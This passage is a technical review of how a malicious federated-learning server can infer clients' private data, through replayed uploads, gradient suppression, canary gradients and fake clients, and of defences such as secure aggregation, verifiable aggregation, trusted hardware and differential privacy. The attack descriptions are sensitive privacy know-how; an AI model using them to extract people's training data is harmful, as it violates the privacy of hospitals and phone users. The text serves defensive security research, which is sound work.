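In some protocols, an honest server sends different models to different clients. Personalised training does this by design, and in asynchronous training the model can change between one client's download and the next. Clients can then compare only the layers or versions they are supposed to share.

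A server that reads individual uploads can evade the comparison by sending A's upload to every client. All the hashes then match, and A still trains on its own model. The other clients receive a model fitted to A's records, so their losses would probably rise and the shared model would stop improving. A could still notice that the model it receives exactly matches its own upload or, if the server imitates Adam, fit Adam to its history. Comparing hashes therefore forces the attacker to disrupt the whole federation, which makes a long attack harder to hide.

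### Hiding individual uploads

Secure aggregation hides individual uploads by masking them. In the protocol Bonawitz and co-workers published in 2017, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random mask, which one adds to its upload and the other subtracts.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to upload the values 6, 8 and 7. A and B share the mask 50, A and C share 20, and B and C share 30.

| Hospital | Calculation | What the server receives |
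|---|---|---|
| A | 6 + 50 + 20 | 76 |
| B | 8 − 50 + 30 | −12 |
| C | 7 − 20 − 30 | −43 |
| Sum | | 21 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the correct sum. The real protocol calculates modulo a large number, which makes each masked value look completely random. The server can't send A's 6 back to A or compute A's pseudo-gradient for Adam. It can run Adam on the combined pseudo-gradient, but an honest FedAdam server does the same.

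This protection fails if only two clients take part and one of them helps the server, because the server can subtract that client's upload from the sum to get the other's. Protocols that tolerate dropouts therefore set a minimum number of participants, below which the server cannot unmask the sum.

Diana and colleagues object that secure aggregation adds considerable computation and prevents the server from detecting harmful uploads by malicious clients. It also does little against crafted weights that keep individual records separable even after client updates are summed. Shi and colleagues recovered most of a client's fine-tuning texts while assuming that secure aggregation was in place.

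### Undoing secure aggregation with different models

Pasquini and colleagues showed that a server can recover an individual upload by controlling what the other clients add to the sum, even if the cryptography is perfect.

In their "gradient suppression" attack, the server sends the target an honest model and everyone else a model whose ReLU neurons are all inactive. The simplest way is to set the weights to zero and the biases to zero or less. The gradients are then zero, except for that of the last layer's bias, which usually has no ReLU after it. Local training leaves all other parameters unchanged, so these clients return them exactly as received. If the inactive model has the value −1 in the example above, B and C both return −1. The server receives the sum 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 and adds 2 to recover A's upload of 6. This works with any number of other clients.

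A server could use this to make replay or Adam imitation possible again, but it would need A's upload in every attacked round. In a 50-round attack, every other client could easily notice that its training had no effect 50 times, although A could not.

Pasquini and colleagues suggest a less obvious version, in which the server sends the target an untrained model and the other clients a well-trained one, so that the target's large update dominates the sum. This version works poorly for replay, because the target's updates shrink and the other clients' updates would soon outweigh them. Gradient suppression as described also fails on a plain linear regression, which has no hidden neurons to switch off. The gradient there is the prediction error times the input, and the server can't make that zero for clients whose records it doesn't know.

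Their "canary-gradient" attack is much harder to notice. The server picks two weights in a normalisation layer and trains the target's model so that these weights get a non-zero gradient only if a particular image is in the batch. It sets the same two weights to zero for the other clients, so they contribute nothing to that part of the sum. In tests on three image collections, the attack never missed an image that was present. Its overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images, and above 96% in the worst configuration. A few zero gradients are normal in honest training, so the other clients would have little reason to suspect an attack, but comparing hashes would still reveal it.

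One remedy the paper considers is for clients to refuse to upload when their gradient is zero, which would leave too few participants for the server to unmask the sum. This stops gradient suppression but not the canary attack. Another remedy, signed comparisons, stops both, but it needs an extra round of messages unless the clients can combine the comparisons with the set-up of secure aggregation.

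The most elegant remedy needs no extra round. Each pair of clients derives its mask from both the shared secret and the model received:

$$\text{mask}_{ij} = F(s_{ij}, \theta_i)$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the secret that clients $i$ and $j$ share, $\theta_i$ is the model that client $i$ received, and $F$ is a function whose output looks random to anyone without the secret. The masks cancel only if both clients received the same model. If the server sends A a different model, A's masks might become 71 and 4 instead of 50 and 20. A then uploads 81, and the sum is 26 instead of 21. The server cannot correct the error because it doesn't know the secrets, so a server that tried replay would lose the whole round's result.

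This remedy also relies on trustworthy public keys. It does not suit asynchronous training, which combines updates from different models by design, and it has no effect if the server sends the same crafted model to everyone.

### Fake clients

The server can also invent participants, which is known as a Sybil attack. If it runs a round with A and 99 fake clients, it knows 99 of the 100 uploads and can subtract them from the sum to recover A's. The fake clients can report the same hash as A and derive the same masks, so neither defence detects them.

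Public keys help only if the authority that issues them checks that each key belongs to a real, separate participant. Five hospitals that have signed a contract can check this themselves, but the owner of a phone cannot tell whether the other 6,499 phones in a round exist.

Random noise limits the damage even if every other participant is fake. Under differential privacy, the noise is large enough that one client's data can change the probability of any published result only slightly. But a malicious server can skip noise it has promised to add, as Pasquini and colleagues point out. The client must therefore either add the noise itself, which usually makes the model much less accurate, or verify that the server's program adds it.

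### Proofs that the server added correctly

In verifiable aggregation, the client receives evidence that the result is the sum of the uploads. This can detect an attack that comparing hashes misses, in which the server sends client A's upload to everyone instead of the correct sum.

In *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*, Zhou (2026) has the clients share a secret list of numbers, one for each weight. Each client multiplies its weights by these numbers and adds the products to get a tag. The clients then check that the tag of the server's sum equals the sum of their own tags. If the secret list is (3, 5), A's upload of (6, 2) has the tag 3 × 6 + 5 × 2 = 28, and B's upload of (8, 1) has the tag 29. The correct sum, (14, 3), has the tag 57, which equals 28 + 29. A server that replays A's model must send (12, 4), because clients divide the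 sum by two. That sum has the tag 56, so the check fails. Without the secret list, the server can pass the check with a wrong sum only by guessing.

Such a check is useful only if the client computes the next model from the verified sum. Pasquini and colleagues note that verification is meaningless if the server alone updates the model. With FedAvg, the client only has to divide the sum, but with FedAdam it would also have to reproduce Adam's step, which requires the previous model and both moving averages. A phone that joins for only one round would need verified copies of all three.

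VeriFL, an earlier scheme, uses a hash with the same additive property: the hashes of the uploads add up to the hash of their sum. *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"* (Guo, 2022) corrected a flaw in the original design. The same upload always has the same hash, so an attacker who has narrowed an upload down to a few candidates can hash each one and look for a match.

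Attribute inference can create this situation. If the server knows a client's whole dataset except whether one person smokes, and can reproduce the training exactly, it can train both versions and compare the hashes. The corrected protocol hashes the masked uploads instead. Clients commit to their masks beforehand and reveal only enough to unmask the total. Guo warns that an attacker can still draw inferences from a correctly computed sum.

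*zkFL* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Each client signs a commitment, a sealed version of its upload, and the server proves that the sealed total matches the signed uploads. But the clients also send the server their uploads unsealed, so a passive server can still study them. The paper leaves such attacks to future work.

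The published steps also leave a gap, because the client checks the proof about the sealed total but not that the model it received is the one inside. A server could apparently attach a valid proof of the honest sum to a replayed model. The server could close the gap by sending the total of the random numbers used for sealing, which would let the client open the sealed total and compare it with the model it received.

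*NOMAI* (Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) has each user split its data into secret shares and distribute them among a small committee of other users, who jointly compute the gradient without seeing the data. The server gets only the total over all committees, so it doesn't have the individual upload that replay needs. But the system also hides the model from users to protect the server's intellectual property, so they couldn't inspect the weights for signs that the server had crafted them for an attack.

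| Scheme | Test | Measured cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | 20,000 weights | 18 ms of client computation and 9.5 ms to verify | two servers that do not collude |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet50, 23.5 million weights | 55 minutes to prove and about half that to verify | trustworthy public keys |
| Sun and colleagues | one training step on handwritten digits | under 0.7 seconds per user with malicious participants | an honest majority |

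The measurements are not directly comparable. If the times for Zhou's scheme grow in proportion to the number of weights, a ResNet18 would take the client about 10 seconds, plus 5 to verify. Clients in the zkFL tests needed 10 to 20 minutes just to seal a ResNet18 update. For ResNet50, they also sent about three times as much data as in ordinary training, and proving 100 rounds would take the server nearly four days. Wang and colleagues propose letting a blockchain's operators verify the proofs, which saves the clients work but adds a wait of about 15 minutes on Ethereum or an hour on Bitcoin.

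A proof of correct addition doesn't rule out crafted weights in the first model, so in Zhou's scheme clients either download a pretrained model from a public source or generate random starting weights from two numbers, one supplied by each server. Neither server can choose the starting weights alone, and every later model is a verified sum of uploads. But the scheme assumes that users follow the protocol, and its verification fails if a server colludes with one of them. That user could reveal the secret list or upload values that turn the sum into a crafted model.

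In other designs, several servers check one another. In *PRoVeFL* (2026), an honest server that finds an error withholds its share of the decrypted result, so the round stops. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), three servers each compute the new model and stop if their hashes differ. That check covers only the servers' own copies, so a client that downloads the model from one server should still get the hash from another.

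### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Through remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement identifying the program running there. A client can compare this statement with published source code before it uploads anything.

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's system. A protected program called the ledger holds the decryption keys. The phone checks the ledger's attestation and an access policy, which lists every program that may process the upload and how many times. The phone then encrypts the upload and attaches the policy to it. The ledger releases keys only to programs that the policy allows, and these programs can be limited to publishing totals with differential privacy.

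These checks cover what happens to the upload, but they don't show that the model sent to the phone is the honest average or that other phones received the same one. Replay still fails because the operator never obtains an individual upload to send back. The noise also limits what crafted weights can reveal, since the guarantee holds for any update the phone produces, even if all the other phones are fake.

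How much this helps depends on the policy. The paper's example requires a privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ of at most 1. If we ignore a negligible chance of failure, an attacker who at first considers two possibilities for a phone's data equally likely could then become at most about 73% sure of one of them, since $e/(1+e) \approx 0.73$. At $\varepsilon = 10$, by the same formula, the attacker could become nearly certain.

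The hardware can also fail. Eichner and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover physical attacks or processor flaws. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) found in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* that a Google insider could learn about encrypted data from the length of messages between protected machines. In their example, the insider fills a count of apps and operating systems with fake users. An intermediate result is 190 bytes long if the real user belongs to a group already in the count, and 217 bytes if the user adds a new group. Memory use leaks similar information.

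Google now pads the messages by random amounts, and the paper proposes a similar defence for memory. The paper lists message timing and memory access patterns as open problems. The two attacks target counting queries, and the paper doesn't test whether similar leaks would expose model updates.

Protected machines are also slower, particularly when they take in a lot of data. Eichner and colleagues add that few specialised machine-learning chips support this kind of protection.

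### What clients get in deployed systems

Companies have deployed several of these protections, but none of the systems below is described as letting clients compare the models they receive.

| System | Can outsiders verify the server's program? | Does the client receive a model to train? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, earlier keyboard training | no | yes |
| Google, newer keyboard training | yes | no |
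| Meta, federated analytics | yes | no |
| Apple, federated learning | no | yes |

Google's earlier system could use secure aggregation, but according to Eichner and colleagues, this did not protect against fake clients. Users also had to trust Google not to send different models to different phones.

The newer keyboard system trains on protected servers and sends no model to the phone, so replay, Adam imitation and model inconsistency cannot be used against it. However, a hardware failure could expose more, because the encrypted upload contains training data instead of a model update. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) explains that this design appeals to Google because it could extend federated learning to large language models. Eichner and colleagues also describe a version that still trains on the phone, where the user would get the guarantees about the upload but none about the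 incoming model.

Meta's system collects statistics from phones but doesn't train models on them. According to *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), the client checks that the server's program matches the published one, that its settings are valid and that the protected hardware itself set up the encrypted connection. Apple encrypts uploads with new keys each round and adds noise to the totals, but Eichner and colleagues report that Apple has published neither the client's nor the server's code. Apple's users have no independent evidence that the server works as described.

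Few phone owners will examine an attestation, but anyone can search Google's public log, which an independent non-profit runs, for policies that are too permissive. The same kind of log could hold the hash of each round's model, so phones could check that they all received the same model without communicating with each other.

A phone owner still has to trust the app that performs the checks. Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that the client code may be part of a proprietary app that outsiders can't rebuild and compare with the published source. Their design also lets phones require an independent auditor's signature on the server's programs, but Google's production system did not use this option as of March 2025.

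## Setting thresholds, responding to alarms and limiting the damage

A client that gets an alarm needs to know how likely it is that the server attacked. That depends on the detector's error rates and on how often the server attacks. Suppose a hospital joins 200 rounds and the server attacks in 10 of them. The detector catches all 10 attacks but also wrongly flags some of the 190 honest rounds.

| False positive rate | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
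|---|---|---|
| 0.339 | 64 | 13% |
| 0.041 | 8 | 56% |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 98% |

Carletti and colleagues measured the first two rates for Scale-MIA with ten clients, the first at the standard thresholds and the second at the conservative ones. The third rate is for 100 clients at the standard thresholds.

In general, if the server attacks in a share $\pi$ of rounds, and the detector has a true positive rate $T$ and a false positive rate $F$, the share of alarms that are real is

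$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

If the server attacks in only one of the 200 rounds, this share falls to 11% at a false positive rate of 0.041 and to 83% at 0.001.

A low false positive rate does not help if $T$ is zero. At the standard thresholds, the loss and gradient checks never flag a replayed round, so against replay, all their alarms are false. A client therefore has to evaluate the formula separately for each attack it needs to detect.

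The threshold also has to allow for the chance that the server never attacks. Suppose one server in a hundred is malicious and attacks in 10 of 200 rounds. At a false positive rate of 0.001, the 99 honest servers cause about 20 false alarms and the malicious one causes 10 real ones, so only about a third of alarms are real. A second alarm about the same server is much stronger evidence. If false alarms were independent, an honest server would cause two or more in less than 2% of 200-round training runs. But they probably aren't independent, since clients with unusual data get more of them.

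### Calibrating on honest rounds

A client can set its own threshold instead of taking one from a paper. It records the detector's score in $N$ rounds that it believes were honest and uses the highest score as the threshold. If honest scores keep the same distribution, the next honest score exceeds the threshold with probability $1/(N+1)$. A hundred rounds give a false positive rate of about 1%, but a rate of 0.1% takes 999 rounds, which is more than most clients will join.

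Scores also change during training. The weight-histogram detector by Gomes and colleagues gives more false alarms in the first few rounds, when honest training changes the weights most. They therefore suggest starting with a high threshold and lowering it over the first five rounds. Each client has to tune its own threshold, since it can't trust the server to coordinate this.

A higher threshold may miss very few of the attacks that damage the model badly, since Carletti and colleagues still detected nearly all of them with conservative settings. But a client with thresholds this high might miss a subtler attack, such as Adam imitation with a small step size.

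Calibration fails if the server was already attacking during the calibration rounds. Suppose 5 of 100 rounds were attacks, attacks always score higher than honest rounds, and the client sets its threshold at the highest score. A later attack of the same kind exceeds the threshold only if it scores higher than all five earlier attacks, so the detector appears sensitive but misses five out of six such attacks on average. The loss and gradient checks have a similar weakness because they rely on the client's last trained model, which the client trained from whatever the server sent.

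A client can estimate each detector's false positive and false negative rates without relying on the server. It divides its own records, or a public dataset, among several simulated clients and runs honest training, the replay attack and the Adam imitation attack on them. The simulated clients should differ about as much as the real ones do, for example by age group or region, or the client will underestimate the false positive rate.

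### What to do after an alarm

The client should check the model before training it. Wang and Li point out that this saves computation, keeps private information from the server and avoids contributing to a compromised model. Gomes and colleagues add that local training can hide the signs of an attack by repairing the model's accuracy.

| Response | Cost to the client | Cost to the shared model |
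|---|---|---|
| Skip the round | no influence on the next model | one client's data for one round |
| Send the last upload again | no new influence on the next model | an outdated contribution |
| Restore suspect neurons | small if false alarms are rare | an update based partly on old weights |
| Leave the federation | all later improvements | all of the client's later data |
| Report the server | time and a possible dispute | none, unless training stops |

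Skipping the round is the usual response to an alarm. Let $C$ be the harm from skipping an honest round and $L$ the harm from answering an attack. Skipping is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above $C/(C+L)$. If answering an attack is 20 times as bad as skipping an honest round, this threshold is about 5%, so the client should skip even when only 13% of alarms are real.

Frequent skipping harms all the clients, though. At a false positive rate of 0.339, a hospital would miss about 64 of its 190 honest rounds. If all ten hospitals had this rate, each honest round would lose about a third of its participants on average. Clients with unusual data would probably skip most often, and the shared model would then fit their data worse. A client that skips a round can keep using its previous model for predictions.

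If the server can read individual uploads, the client could instead resend its last one. The server already has that upload, so it learns nothing new about the client's records, whichever attack it is using. In an honest round, the outdated upload slows training slightly. This follows from how the attacks work, but nobody appears to have tested it.

Gomes and colleagues' histogram detector responds by restoring neurons, which lets the client keep training. This reduced their attacks to guessing. For example, when the server tried to learn whether a phone's owner was at home, the 90% confidence interval for its score was 49.7% to 55.1%, and guessing would score 50%. In the sign-reading attack, the restored neuron responded to more than 90% of other people's records, so its gradient no longer singled out the target.

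This works only if the server has tampered with a few neurons, and in a replay attack there are none to single out. A false alarm can also cause more false alarms, because the client keeps the old weights as its reference for a flagged neuron. Honest changes then build up and may trigger the detector again in the next round.

A client needs much stronger evidence to leave than to skip a round, and leaving does not undo what the server has already learned. If false alarms are independent and the false positive rate is 0.001, a client that leaves at the first alarm has an 18% chance of abandoning an honest server within 200 rounds. At a rate of 0.041, that chance exceeds 50% after 17 rounds. An exact match with the client's own upload, in a round where other clients certainly took part, is a better reason to leave.

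When Carletti and colleagues' algorithm detects crafted weights, it stops training and notifies the server. Notifying the server helps if an outsider has broken into an honest operator's system, but a malicious operator would learn which manipulation failed. So the client should first tell the other participants, an auditor or a regulator. It should keep the suspect model and, if possible, the server's signature on it, because without the signature the server can deny having sent the model. If the client suspects a replay, it should share only the model's hash.

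### What differential privacy guarantees

No detector catches everything, so a client may also want to limit what a missed attack reveals. Differential privacy does this with random noise. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

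At $\varepsilon = 1$, one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 8$, this limit is about 3,000, which guarantees very little.

The usual method is DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent. As *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) explains, it limits the size of the gradients and adds Gaussian noise to them. For a batch of $B$ records with gradients $g_i$, the client uses

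$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{G}{\|g_i\|}\right) + z\right)$$

where $G$ is the greatest length allowed for one record's gradient and the noise $z$ has standard deviation $\sigma G$ on each weight. If the client does this itself, the guarantee holds for any model the server sends, because no choice of weights can make one record contribute more than $G$.

Differential privacy limits what a record's presence in the data reveals, but an attacker can still use patterns in other people's records. If smokers generally have much higher medical bills, a differentially private model can learn this. An attacker who knows that someone's bill is high can then guess that they smoke, even if their record was never in the data.

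### Adam imitation against DP-SGD

Diana and colleagues tested their attacks on neural networks trained with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 1$. They attacked one randomly chosen client.

| Attack at $\varepsilon = 1$ | Income-L (% correct) | Income-A (% correct) | Medical (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest models, loss comparison | 48.69 | 58.08 | 94.19 |
| Adam imitation, 10 rounds, loss comparison | 62.04 | 57.60 | 93.96 |
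| Adam imitation, 50 rounds, loss comparison | 71.37 | 57.25 | 94.30 |
| Replay, 50 rounds, gradient matching with oracle | 77.67 | 54.42 | 91.09 |
| Reference: optimal local model, loss comparison | 79.33 | 58.53 | 94.30 |

On Income-L, 50 rounds of Adam imitation added 23 percentage points to the loss comparison despite the noise. On the other two datasets, tampering made almost no difference. The Medical result would make sense if smoking strongly affects the bill, because the attacker would then need only the general pattern.

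These figures are not directly comparable with the main, noise-free results, because those cover all clients. On Income-A, the reference scored 78.31% in the main experiment but 58.53% here. If neither experiment added noise when computing the optimal local model, noise can't explain that drop, and the chosen client must have been a harder target. A fair test would attack the same clients with and without noise. It would also report how much the noise worsened the predictions, which this one does not.

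### Noise against crafted and trained weights

The success of membership inference depends on the noise mechanism as well as on $\varepsilon$. Nguyen and colleagues used a mechanism called BitRand to obtain the success rates given earlier. When they tested another, called OME, at stated values of $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 10, the attack was still right about 90% of the time on two datasets and over 95% on the third, while the model's accuracy hardly changed.

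A true guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ would rule out such results, since it caps the attacker's success at about 73%. OME as they ran it therefore seems to protect records much less than its stated $\varepsilon$ implies. An auditor should check the noise mechanism as well as the value of $\varepsilon$, especially because clients usually rely on the server to supply both, as Nguyen and colleagues note.

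A client also has to track its total privacy loss across training rounds and stop participating when it reaches a set limit. The noise in DP-SGD has a mean of zero, so a server that requests the same gradient repeatedly can average the noise away. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that at $\varepsilon = 8$ or more per round, a server needs fewer than 100 rounds to recover the gradient of one planted neuron. With eight such neurons, it needs about 10 rounds at $\varepsilon = 7.5$. This is consistent with the definition of differential privacy, which implies that each further answer weakens the total guarantee.

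Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models*, proved how well a simpler attack must work when clients add noise to their records. The server sets two layers by hand so that one neuron responds only to records within a small distance of the target. Let $P$ be the probability that noise moves a record further than this from its true value, $n$ the number of records and $m$ the number of values a noisy record can take. The attack's success rate is at least

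$$1 - \frac{P}{2}\cdot\frac{n+m-1}{m-1}$$

With 100 records, a million possible values and $P = 0.1$, the server is right at least 95% of the time. More noise raises $P$ and weakens the attack. But in experiments on image classifiers, enough noise to stop the attack also made the model much less accurate.

Inspecting the weights would be a less demanding defence here. Every neuron in the first crafted layer has a single non-zero weight, either 1 or −1. With 512 inputs, the entropy of these weights is about 0.02 bits, and Carletti and colleagues' standard check raises an alarm below 3 bits. The entropy was calculated from the published weights, but the check was not run on them.

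Researchers disagree about how well noise prevents reconstruction. *Cutting Through Privacy* reports no robust defence against its attack except noise added by the client. Wang and Li write that commonly used differential privacy does not stop SEER, and Gong and colleagues report that their own attack remained effective against differential privacy. These claims are compatible if the failed defences added too little noise. Gomes and colleagues object that limiting gradient sizes does nothing to a planted neuron, whose gradient is already small. They are right about limits used alone, but a small gradient is also easier to hide with noise.

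*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) calculates a minimum reconstruction error under DP-SGD rather than testing attacks one by one. This minimum holds for every model and loss function, so weights crafted by a malicious server should not be able to push the error below it. The paper also plots the minimum beside the trained model's accuracy, so a client can see how much accuracy is lost at each level of protection. With too little noise, the minimum falls to zero and no longer guarantees any protection.

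### Who adds the noise

To preserve accuracy, some systems have each client add only a small share of the noise, so only the total is fully protected. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) warns that fake clients can leave out their shares, which weakens the protection for real clients. If 99 of 100 participants are fake and add nothing, the remaining noise has a tenth of the intended standard deviation.

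The same paper describes a risk in systems that correlate noise across rounds so that they can add less of it. A malicious server can repeat a round with a different group of clients, use the correlation to work out the earlier noise, and recover past updates.

A client that adds all its own noise avoids both problems but makes the shared model less accurate. With $N$ equal clients, the noise in the average is $\sqrt{N}$ times as large as it would be if a trusted party added it once to the total, or about 3 times as large for ten hospitals and 81 times for 6,500 phones. A hospital may be able to tolerate this, particularly if it has many records. For phones, it is more practical to have verified server hardware add the noise.
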